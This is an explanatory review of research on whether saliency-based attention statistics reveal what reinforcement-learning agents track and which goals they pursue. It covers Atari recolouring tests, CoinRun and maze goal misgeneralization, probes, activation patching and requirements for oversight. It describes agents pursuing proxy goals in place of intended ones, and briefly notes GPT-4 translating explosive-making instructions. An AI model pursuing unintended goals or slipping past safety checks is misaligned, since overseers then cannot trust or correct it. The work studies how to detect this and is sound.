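| Agent | Pong, lazy opponent | Breakout, all bricks red | Breakout, paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 → −15 | 123 → 144 | 123 → 4 |
| C51 | 5 → −13 | 41 → 23 | 41 → 2 |
| PPO | 18 → −15 | 391 → 413 | 391 → 4 |
| IMPALA | 9 → 6 | 303 → 247 | 303 → 76 |
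| i-DQN | 19 → −18 | 259 → 103 | 259 → 8 |
| M-DQN | 20 → −16 | 284 → 261 | 284 → 15 |

### Recoloured bricks

The best evidence in favour of attention profiles also comes from Breakout, in the experiment where Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. The DQN agents, like the QR-DQN agents, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, three times the share in the A2C and PPO agents. The researchers measured the effect of the new colour on the score:

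$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

A fall from 400 points to 20 gives −0.95. The result approached −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN agents, which means they scored almost nothing, but stayed close to 0 for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any agent. The size of the change in the picture alone therefore does not explain the failures.

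Here the profiles distinguished the agents that would fail from those that wouldn't, which makes this a more demanding test than showing that a salient object matters to one agent. It supports the claim that the brightness of the bricks affects the DQN and QR-DQN agents' actions. (These agents see greyscale frames, so a new colour reaches them only as a new brightness.)

This result is weaker evidence that the agents use the bricks to decide where to send the ball. Unusually bright or dark bricks might make it harder for the network to detect the ball, and the agents would then fail for a reason unrelated to strategy. An experimenter could test this by keeping the colours the same and removing bricks from one side or the other. If the agents then moved differently when the ball followed the same path, their policy would depend on where the bricks are.

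The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 40 agents were trained with only four algorithms, and the two algorithms whose agents failed both estimate the value of each action and learn repeatedly from past moments stored in a replay buffer. Either of these shared features could produce both the saliency on the bricks and the failures. It would help to know whether agents with more saliency on the bricks also lost more points than others trained with the same algorithm.

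Beylier and colleagues ran a partial test by varying the size of the replay buffer from 100 to a million stored moments. They suspected that reusing rare moments many times makes an agent more sensitive to particular arrangements of bricks. In agents with larger buffers, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks and reached similar scores in the normal game. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

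This adds useful evidence because the attention and the failures change together while the algorithm stays the same. But a larger buffer changes many things about training, so it may cause both without one causing the other. Each setting also had only three agents. An overseer who only wants a warning sign may not need the attention to cause the failures, as long as the two keep changing together in new cases.

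The red-brick results in the table are a reason for caution. When the bricks changed colour, the performance of Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents collapsed, while the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested scored slightly higher. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because the agents were trained differently and the new colours may have differed in brightness, but they do show that DQN agents don't always fail when the bricks change colour. It would be useful to measure the attention profiles of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested, because low saliency on the bricks would explain the difference.

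Recolouring the paddle and ball badly hurt the performance of all six kinds of agent, including PPO. This fits saliency profiles in which the ball and paddle account for most of the total, but almost anyone would have predicted the result without a profile.

#### What the significance test covers

Beylier and colleagues also tested whether attention profiles differ between algorithms, using a method called ANOSIM. It calculates the distance between every pair of profiles, ranks the distances, and compares pairs from different algorithms with pairs from the same one:

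$$R = \frac{\bar{r}_B - \bar{r}_W}{n(n-1)/4}$$

Here $\bar{r}_B$ is the average rank of the distances between algorithms, $\bar{r}_W$ is the average rank of the distances within them, and $n$ is the number of agents. A result of 0 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation. The results were 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man.

To get a p-value, the researchers shuffled the algorithm labels 99 times and recalculated $R$ each time. If $b$ of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

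$$p = \frac{b+1}{99+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when no shuffled result is as large as the observed one. The text correctly reports p = 0.01, but the figure captions incorrectly give p < 0.01. The separation is so strong that more shuffles would almost certainly give a smaller p-value, so the error doesn't matter in practice.

The test shows that agents trained with different algorithms have different profiles, which could be true even if profiles had nothing to do with behaviour. The researchers also treat each algorithm and its settings as one package, and the replay-buffer experiment shows that changing a single setting can change the profile a lot. The differences therefore apply to these training set-ups and may not hold for the algorithms in general.

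### A choice between two balls

The two-ball Pong experiments connect attention to behaviour more directly. The second ball brings no reward in the distractor version, but in the dual version the agent gains a point for each hit and loses one for each miss. Beylier and colleagues tested 20 trained agents from each version on 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls.

The agents usually went for the ball that had received more saliency, which was the first ball in the distractor version and the second ball in the dual version. This supports the claim that the agents use the balls in choosing actions. But a person who knew the rewards could have predicted the same choices without saliency maps, so the result doesn't show that the saliency profile adds information.

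Agents trained on the distractor version kept some saliency on the worthless second ball and still went for it in some trials, which is harder to predict from the rewards. Beylier and colleagues describe this as misallocated attention that can reveal unintended strategies. The agents may also just have had trouble telling the balls apart.

The balls are white and yellow, but the agents receive greyscale images. The usual conversion multiplies the red, green and blue values by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 and adds the results. The white ball (236, 236, 236) becomes 236 and the yellow ball (255, 255, 0) becomes about 226, which is nearly the same on a scale from 0 to 255.

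This weakens a control experiment in which the researchers swapped the balls' colours, because the swap barely changes what the agents see. The main text cites the experiment as evidence that the agents' choices stayed the same, but the appendix describes attention profiles, not choices. The researchers also trained new agents with the swapped colours instead of testing the original agents on them. New agents could learn to recognise whichever ball brought the reward, so their profiles can't show whether the original agents relied on brightness.

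In the distractor version, the balls also follow the same rules of movement. The opponent's paddle may be the clearest way to tell them apart, because Beylier and colleagues programmed it to stay level with the first ball. An agent could learn to hit whichever ball is level with that paddle. It would then choose the right ball in most trials while depending on the same proxy cue as the agents in ordinary Pong.

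An experimenter could check this by making the opponent follow the second ball during the choice test. Agents that recognise the first ball by its own appearance or movement should still go for it. If the agents switch to the second ball, they were using the opponent to identify the first.

### Moving buttons

The last of these tests is about which senses an agent relies on. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In each trial, a display showed a colour and the agent had four seconds to press the matching button. The agents received visual input and proprioceptive information, which describes the arm's position and movement. More of their saliency fell on the proprioceptive information than on the visual input.

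The researchers suggested that the agents didn't need to look at the buttons because the buttons never moved. An agent could check the colour on the display and then make a memorised movement. To test this, the researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. Their saliency on the buttons was significantly higher.

One version of the paper describes the comparison as a two-sample t-test and another as a paired test. The difference matters because a paired test compares matched individuals, and agents that trained separately have no obvious partners. The reported numbers settle the question. The effect size was 1.31, which for two separate groups of ten gives:

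$$t = 1.31 \times \sqrt{10/2} \approx 2.93$$

With 18 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.009, as reported. A paired test with the same effect size would have given about 0.003. The researchers therefore almost certainly ran the right test and wrote "paired" by mistake.

The gap in performance between the two groups is a bigger problem. The agents trained with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average and those trained with moving buttons scored −4.5, so the comparison is between agents that had learned the task and agents that mostly hadn't. Extra saliency on the buttons might be part of a better strategy or typical of agents that are struggling. Beylier and colleagues reasonably attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

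A similar comparison in custom Pong avoids this problem, because the researchers considered only versions that the agents could learn. They made the ball faster without changing the speed of the paddles or the appearance of any object. The agents' saliency on their own paddle rose until it exceeded that on the opponent's. A change in the picture can't explain this, and the researchers suggest that a faster ball leaves less room for error in positioning the paddle. However, they studied only three agents in each condition and didn't test how the agents used their paddle's position.

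Both experiments show that changing the training changes the saliency profile, but they do not show how the agents use the information. For the arm, the obvious test is to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones, but Beylier and colleagues report no such test. Agents that reached for the old positions would be relying on memorised movements, as the researchers suspected, while agents that reached for the new positions would be using the buttons' location despite its low saliency.

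## Can an attention statistic identify an agent's goal?

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and touching it ends the level. In the usual version of the game, the coin is always at the far right, beside a wall. An agent whose goal is to get the coin would therefore play these levels the same way as an agent whose goal is to get as far right as it can.

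Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe the problem with two reward functions, $R$ for getting the coin and $R'$ for reaching the right-hand end:

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi^R$ is a policy that maximises $R$, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training levels, and $\mathcal{E}'$ is a set of new levels in which the coin can be anywhere. The trained policy matches both ideal policies on the training levels, but on the new levels it matches only one, in this case the wrong one.

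A saliency map is calculated from the network's weights and the screen, so the map of a training level is the same whether we describe the agent as seeking the coin or as heading right. Averaging thousands of these maps doesn't show which description is correct, because each map fits both.

Watching the agent play has the same limitation. If both goals lead to the same play, watching a million training levels doesn't change the relative odds of the two goals. This is an extreme case of the reverse inference problem in gaze research.

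The argument about maps is incomplete because it compares two descriptions of one network, when training could have produced either of two networks, one that would chase a moved coin and one that would ignore it. Their maps might differ on the training levels even though they act the same way there. Suppose 60% of coin-seeking networks put most of their saliency on the coin, and so do 40% of networks that just head right. If both kinds are equally common, seeing such a map raises the probability that the agent seeks the coin from 50% to 60%. To measure those percentages, researchers would need many agents whose goals they already knew, for example because they had deliberately built them in.

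### What did the CoinRun agents do?

At least three goals fit an agent that plays the usual levels well.

| Possible goal | What might be salient | Change to the level that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | The coin and the hazards | Put the coin somewhere else |
| Reach the end wall | The wall and the hazards | Let the agent pass through the wall |
| Keep moving right | The hazards and platforms | Make both changes |

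An agent's goal only loosely predicts which objects will have high saliency. An agent that seeks the coin could use the wall to work out where the coin will be, and an agent that seeks the wall could use the coin as a sign that the wall is near.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent trained on the usual levels. They used integrated gradients to measure how features in one hidden layer affected the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Some features responded to coins, saws or enemies. Coins usually raised the estimate, as expected if the agent's goal were to get the coin.

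The researchers also tested some of their interpretations by editing the network. When they removed its saw feature, the share of levels the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from enemies barely changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid saws. It also had other ways to detect them, because making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.20%. A second edit removed an enemy feature, but neither edit involved the coin. When other researchers later moved the coin, the same network ran past it to the end of the level.

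Hilton and colleagues had noticed that every level ended with both a coin and a long wall, so networks could divide credit between the two features in different ways. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Their estimates would be about the same in training, but the coin would receive three times as much credit in the second network. Maps can therefore differ between networks for reasons unrelated to their goals.

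#### Moving the coin and opening the wall

Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested the candidate goals directly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

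An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced their behavior somewhat.

When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was not to reach the wall. A viewer could reasonably have concluded otherwise from the attribution maps and the agent's estimate of future reward. The researchers calculated the maps from gradients of that estimate, and the wall was at least as prominent in them as the coin. The estimate itself was highest near the end of the level, just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of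 a coin made no discernible difference to it.

The maps described the reward estimate, but the policy responded to something else. An attention profile calculated from a layer that feeds both outputs could mix what affects the reward estimate with what affects the policy. The wall test is strong evidence against a goal of staying at the wall, but weaker evidence against a goal of touching it. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall once would have succeeded before passing through it. Every training level also ended at the wall, so the agent never had a chance to learn to stop there.

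#### How often does an agent get the coin by accident?

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the moved-coin test on 50,000 levels. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. With so many levels, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers suggest the trained agent was just better at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The invisible-coin baseline is a fairer comparison because it separates skill from interest in the coin.

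They then ran an algorithm on unrewarded images from 50 new levels, and it produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, while one that pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, and the researchers were testing their own product. Unlike the standard agent, the new agent also trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, so practice might explain part of the gain. The algorithm could propose both goals, but a person had to supply the information needed to choose between them.

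### Can maps of new situations separate the goals?

When the coin is moved, the two goals lead to different actions and could also produce different maps of the new levels. When researchers applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally stopped receiving positive attribution. This was a useful clue, but the tools display only the most important features, so they could have left out a weak response to the coin. The new levels also came from a slightly different version of the game.

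Anyone who can show the network a new screen can also see which action it chooses. If the coin is behind the agent and the agent keeps going right, that action is more direct evidence about its goal than a saliency map. The map is more useful when the next few actions would be the same whether the goal was to reach the coin or to go right, or as a hint about which object to move in the next test.

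*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior, from levels where they do not. To tell whether agents were pursuing the wrong goal or had lost skill, the researchers also measured how well the agents did on non-distinguishing levels and how well they achieved the proxy goal.

Someone has to think of both goals before they can design a level that distinguishes them. In Pong, researchers thought of hiding the opponent only after they examined a readable policy and saw how much it relied on the opponent's paddle.

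### Does knowing how networks learn narrow the candidates?

If an agent's behaviour in training can't change the odds between two goals, the starting odds matter. Networks learn some things more easily than others, so one goal may be more likely before anyone tests the agent.

An early experiment seemed to show a preference for colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

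In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes to investigate why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that shrinking the original screens for the network made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they fixed this and simplified the mazes, most agents still preferred the gem. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed.

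The explanation seems to be how the computer encodes colour. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue. An agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the choice makes no difference in training. An agent that uses the green channel can still see a green line, but a red line may be nearly invisible to it. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and green lines. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

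A saliency map of any of these agents could be bright over the yellow line. Langosco and colleagues averaged their CoinRun maps over the colour channels, and doing the same here would hide the difference between the maze agents. Keeping the channels separate might reveal it, so this is one of the more promising cases for saliency, though the researcher would still have to suspect that the channels mattered.

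Some goals were also very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Knowing what networks usually learn would not have identified that agent.

#### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young (2026) made such predictions systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with a second target later in training. They then recorded each agent's choices between the objects in 276 pairs. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Object scores based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

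Their model starts with a list $\phi$ of an object's features, such as red and cross-shaped. A matrix $S$, fitted to the agents' choices, describes how strongly each feature affects learning. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on an object with features $\phi$, the model gives another object, with features $\phi'$, the value:

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^T\phi}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}$$

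The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent pursues its target. Suppose $S$ gives colour a strength of 1 and shape a strength of 2, with no interaction between them. After training on a red cross, the denominator is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. A blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5, so the agent should prefer the blue cross. In the real mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested.

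When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. Two agents might therefore play their current game equally well but have different goals because of what they learned earlier.

This is good evidence that training history can narrow the candidates. But the researchers trained each agent from a single random seed, and the seed made a large difference in the colour experiments. They also used only one algorithm and one type of network, and the model's numbers came from watching similar agents choose between objects in new mazes. Knowing how networks learn can reduce the number of experiments an overseer needs, but that knowledge depends on experiments with other agents.

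The two goals don't even have to agree perfectly in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that gained reward for eating apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but brought no reward. During its 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, and collecting shields worked well enough. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

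### Can researchers read a goal from inside the network?

A network's weights determine what it will do in every situation, so in principle they contain the information that maps of training levels leave out. A large neural network is much harder to read than a small policy, but a person can read a policy directly if it is small enough. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), for example, a decision-tree agent solved a game in which the goal square and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the researchers tested this by building levels with the goal and lava in new places.

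Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

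The mouse's choice depended partly on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes separated, was right 82.4% of the time. An average attention statistic for the cheese would combine cases where the mouse went for the cheese with cases where it didn't.

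The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, whose activity tracked the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activity with their activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The mouse therefore used the cheese's location to choose where to go. The channels probably also carried a little other information, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

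The researchers could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. In one example, when the substituted activity indicated cheese far from that corner, the mouse ignored it. So an agent can track an object and use that information while heading somewhere else.

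In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through mazes written as text. A nonlinear probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, and its estimate of the goal's position was usually less than two squares off. Another probe used the model's activations after it had reasoned about the maze to predict its next move with 66% accuracy.

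The researchers also used the decoded mazes to interpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe decoded. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal but represented the maze inaccurately. Some of these moves must be right in the decoded maze by coincidence, though, since more than one of the four possible moves can be right.

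These probes found the square that the prompt specified as the model's destination. This does not establish that reaching the square is the model's goal, just as tracking the cheese did not establish that the cheese was the mouse's goal. The model also tended to pick up keys that had no use. When two routes were equally short and one had a key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the information did not change the model's actions. Editing all layers did, but only at certain positions in the text, so the link between the information the probes read and the model's actions remains uncertain.

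### Goals defined by interventions

Some researchers define a goal by what an agent would do if circumstances changed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

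In simplified form, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends an outcome $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility from what it actually does, and the right side is its expected utility from doing something else, with $Y$ fixed as it would have been under $\pi$. Suppose the fire costs Bob 2 and the insurance pays 10, so starting the fire is worth 8. If the money is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, so the condition holds. If only the car's destruction is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 0, so the condition fails. The full definition also handles outcomes that an agent intends only in combination.

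An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, based on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. In CoinRun, they find that the standard agent does not intend to get the coin, because it keeps heading for the end of the level even when the coin is directly in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places does change its behaviour, so they conclude that it intends to get the coin.

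This test changes whether the agent still has to act to get the coin, so it gives evidence about why the coin affects the agent's output. A perturbation map, which blurs the coin in the network's input, can show that the coin has an effect.

The behavioural version can give wrong answers because an agent may change its behaviour for an unrelated reason. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The two versions of the definition are equivalent only for an agent that responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so, which no real system does perfectly.

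#### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. They consider policies that achieve the goal to different degrees but are otherwise as random as possible, and choose the one that best predicts what the agent does. For a single choice between $n$ actions, the score is:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a)}{1/n}\right]$$

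where $p$ is one of those policies and $a$ is the agent's action. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is on the right, and the mouse goes right 90% of the time. The score is $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53. It would be 1 if the mouse always went right and 0 if it chose at random.

If the exit is also on the right, the goal of reaching the exit scores 0.53 too. The measure can distinguish between goals only in situations where they predict different behaviour, so the problem with CoinRun's training levels arises again.

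*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that adding more situations would not fully solve this. Even if a mouse always finds the cheese, its goal could be to eat that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Each of these goals can be divided further, and probes have the same problem because someone has to decide which goals to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

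Their argument is persuasive against the idea of finding an agent's one true goal and describing it in complete detail. But an overseer often needs to know less than that. To decide whether a CoinRun agent is fit to collect coins, an overseer only needs to know whether it will turn back for a coin it has passed, and can test this by placing coins behind it.

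## What would make attention statistics reliable enough for oversight?

An overseer who can put a coin behind a CoinRun agent and watch what it does has little need of a saliency map. Attention statistics would be more useful where such tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, or where nobody has thought of the right one. To rely on a statistic in those cases, an overseer would want evidence of seven things:

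1. A claim that could be false. The researcher says what the number is supposed to show and what result would count against it.
2. Stability. The number stays roughly the same for other random seeds, other game frames and other reasonable ways of labelling the objects.
3. Dependence on learned weights. The number changes when random weights replace what the network has learned.
4. Independent agreement. A measurement that does not use saliency leads to the same conclusion.
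5. Correct predictions. The researcher chooses a change to the game, writes down what the statistic implies the agent will do, and only then runs the test.
6. Success on known cases. The statistic identifies the goals of agents whose goals other researchers planted.
7. Added value. An overseer who has the statistic makes better decisions than one who has only behavioural tests.

### How far does the five-part framework go?

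Beylier and colleagues designed a framework to stop researchers from inventing explanations to fit their saliency maps. It has five parts: turn the maps into numbers, compare the numbers across controlled conditions, test the agent's behaviour, track the numbers through training, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

| Requirement | Closest part of the framework | Evidence so far |
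|---|---|---|
| Claim that could be false | Behavioural tests | Some clear claims, but most readings of saliency maps go untested |
| Stability | Turning maps into numbers | Good across seeds and frames, weaker across labels |
| Dependence on learned weights | Following training | Profiles change during training, but the output layer's influence is unknown |
| Independent agreement | Other saliency methods | Methods often agree, but they all analyse the same network |
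| Correct predictions | Behavioural tests | Some results fit, but none come from a preregistered test |
| Success on known cases | Controlled conditions | Profiles reflect known rewards in two-ball Pong, but nobody had to identify the rewards blind |
| Added value | None | Untested |

Comparing agents trained under different conditions can remove some measurement errors. Suppose the ball's size adds 10 percentage points to its share of saliency, whatever the agent has learned. Agents trained with one reward might show 30% on the ball and agents trained with another 45%. Both figures are too high, but the difference of 15 points is correct. This only works if the ball looks the same in both conditions. An overseer approving a single agent may have nothing to compare it with, so the framework is better suited to studying what shapes attention than to auditing one agent.

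Tracking saliency throughout training can reveal changes in an agent before they appear in its performance. In Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle before performance noticeably improved. In custom Pong, it settled first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle, and finally on the agent's own paddle, at about the time the agent began to play better. If a new agent departed from the usual sequence, an overseer would have a reason to stop and test it.

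Most tests of stability covered one agent at a time. Beylier and colleagues tried 3,072 combinations of two settings, the number of frames and the share of relevance to keep, on single agents, and tested labelling errors on just one agent, with three random repeats. How much stability is enough depends on the decision. If an overseer rejects any agent with more than 30% of its saliency on the opponent's paddle, a labelling change that moves one agent from 28% to 32% matters more than one that moves another from 50% to 60%.

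### What should researchers report?

Eye-tracking researchers have already had to agree on what readers need to know about a measurement. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023) set out a 14-item checklist in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*. They started from 69 anonymous suggestions and chose the final items by discussion and voting.

The guideline builds on a 2022 paper about how these items affect recordings. Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues later retracted that paper, explaining in *Retraction Note* (2024) that it supported a number of statements with two references it should not have used. The checklist is still useful because it covers basic facts about the equipment and the analysis. Several of its items have natural equivalents for attention statistics.

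| Item in an eye-tracking study | Equivalent for an attention statistic |
|---|---|
| Software versions | The saliency method, its settings and the version of the code |
| Calibration | Results on agents already known to depend on a particular object |
| Measurement uncertainty | The spread across seeds, frames and labels |
| Data processing | The output the calculation starts from, the treatment of negative values, and whether it sums or averages |
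| Data loss | The share of frames rejected and the share of saliency on unlabelled background |

The choice of which output to explain can matter a great deal. Poolpol and colleagues compared maps that explained one diagnosis with maps averaged over all possible diagnoses. With Grad-CAM, a popular method, averaging worsened the score on a deletion test from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random ranking. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so averaging may not be the only cause. A reader who sees only "Grad-CAM" in a methods section can't tell which version the researchers used.

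Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for saliency methods. They trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, what path connects the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. If researchers report these choices, others may be able to work out why their results differ.

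A checklist helps only if people follow it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies, found that 18 fully reported the eye tracker and its model, but only 11 adequately described calibration. Nine clearly identified the algorithm that detected fixations or saccades, and seven gave all the thresholds needed to reproduce its results.

Even a complete report shows only how the researchers calculated the number. Using it as a measure of tracking still requires separate evidence.

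### Probes and activation patching

Some of that evidence could come from the network's activations. If a probe can estimate the ball's height more accurately from the activations than from the raw pixels, the network has probably done some of the processing needed to extract the height, but it may not use that information.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Researchers did this with the maze-solving mouse by replacing the activity of the channels that followed the cheese.

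Suppose $y$ is a Pong agent's score for moving up minus its score for moving down. In frame $A$, the ball is above the paddle and $y$ is 4. Frame $B$ is the same except that the ball is below the paddle, and $y$ is −4. The experimenter copies the activity of a few neurons from $B$ into the run on $A$, and $y$ becomes −2. The size of the effect is:

$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_A}{y_B - y_A} = \frac{-2 - 4}{-4 - 4} = 0.75$$

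Those neurons moved the output three quarters of the way from one result to the other. To check that they carry the ball's position and not something else, the experimenter can copy their activity from a third frame, where the ball is in the same place as in $A$ but the displayed score is different. If they do carry the position, the output should stay close to 4. The experimenter can also patch the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

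Saliency shows which parts of the screen the output responds to, but not what the network computes from them. A probe can find a quantity that no single pixel contains, such as the ball's speed, and patching can show whether that quantity affects the action. Together, they come much closer than saliency does to testing the claim that an agent tracks the ball.

Probing and patching can also correct a misleading statistic. If a Pong agent has little saliency on the ball because it relies on the opponent's paddle, a probe might still find the ball's height, and patching might show that the agent acts on it. But a probe trained on ordinary play might be reading the paddle's height instead. Testing it on frames where the opponent stands still would show which height it reads.

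Patching, like blurring an object, can miss the effect of information that has a second copy, and it may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Probes and patching are useful checks on saliency because they mostly fail for different reasons, and Beylier and colleagues suggest adding causal probing to attention profiles. However, neither method can identify a goal if the experimenter uses only situations in which every candidate goal leads to the same action.

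### Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspected?

Checking whether an agent relies on the opponent's paddle is much easier if someone already suspects that it does, but for oversight, the faults nobody has thought of are more worrying.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in image classifiers. They trained some networks on images in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background was a reliable signal of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In normal networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

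They then compared maps from four saliency methods, using a score that is 1 for identical images. In one task, the networks estimated age from hand X-rays. On X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Someone who already suspected that the network relied on the tag could therefore use the maps to confirm it. But the normal network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network did not rely on the tag. A person who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

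The researchers used X-rays without the tag to imitate an unsuspected fault. The similarity between the faulty network's maps and the normal network's was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. That seems right for guided backpropagation, but by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so the other methods' maps did differ between the two networks. However, maps from two normal networks might also differ, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray points to a tag.

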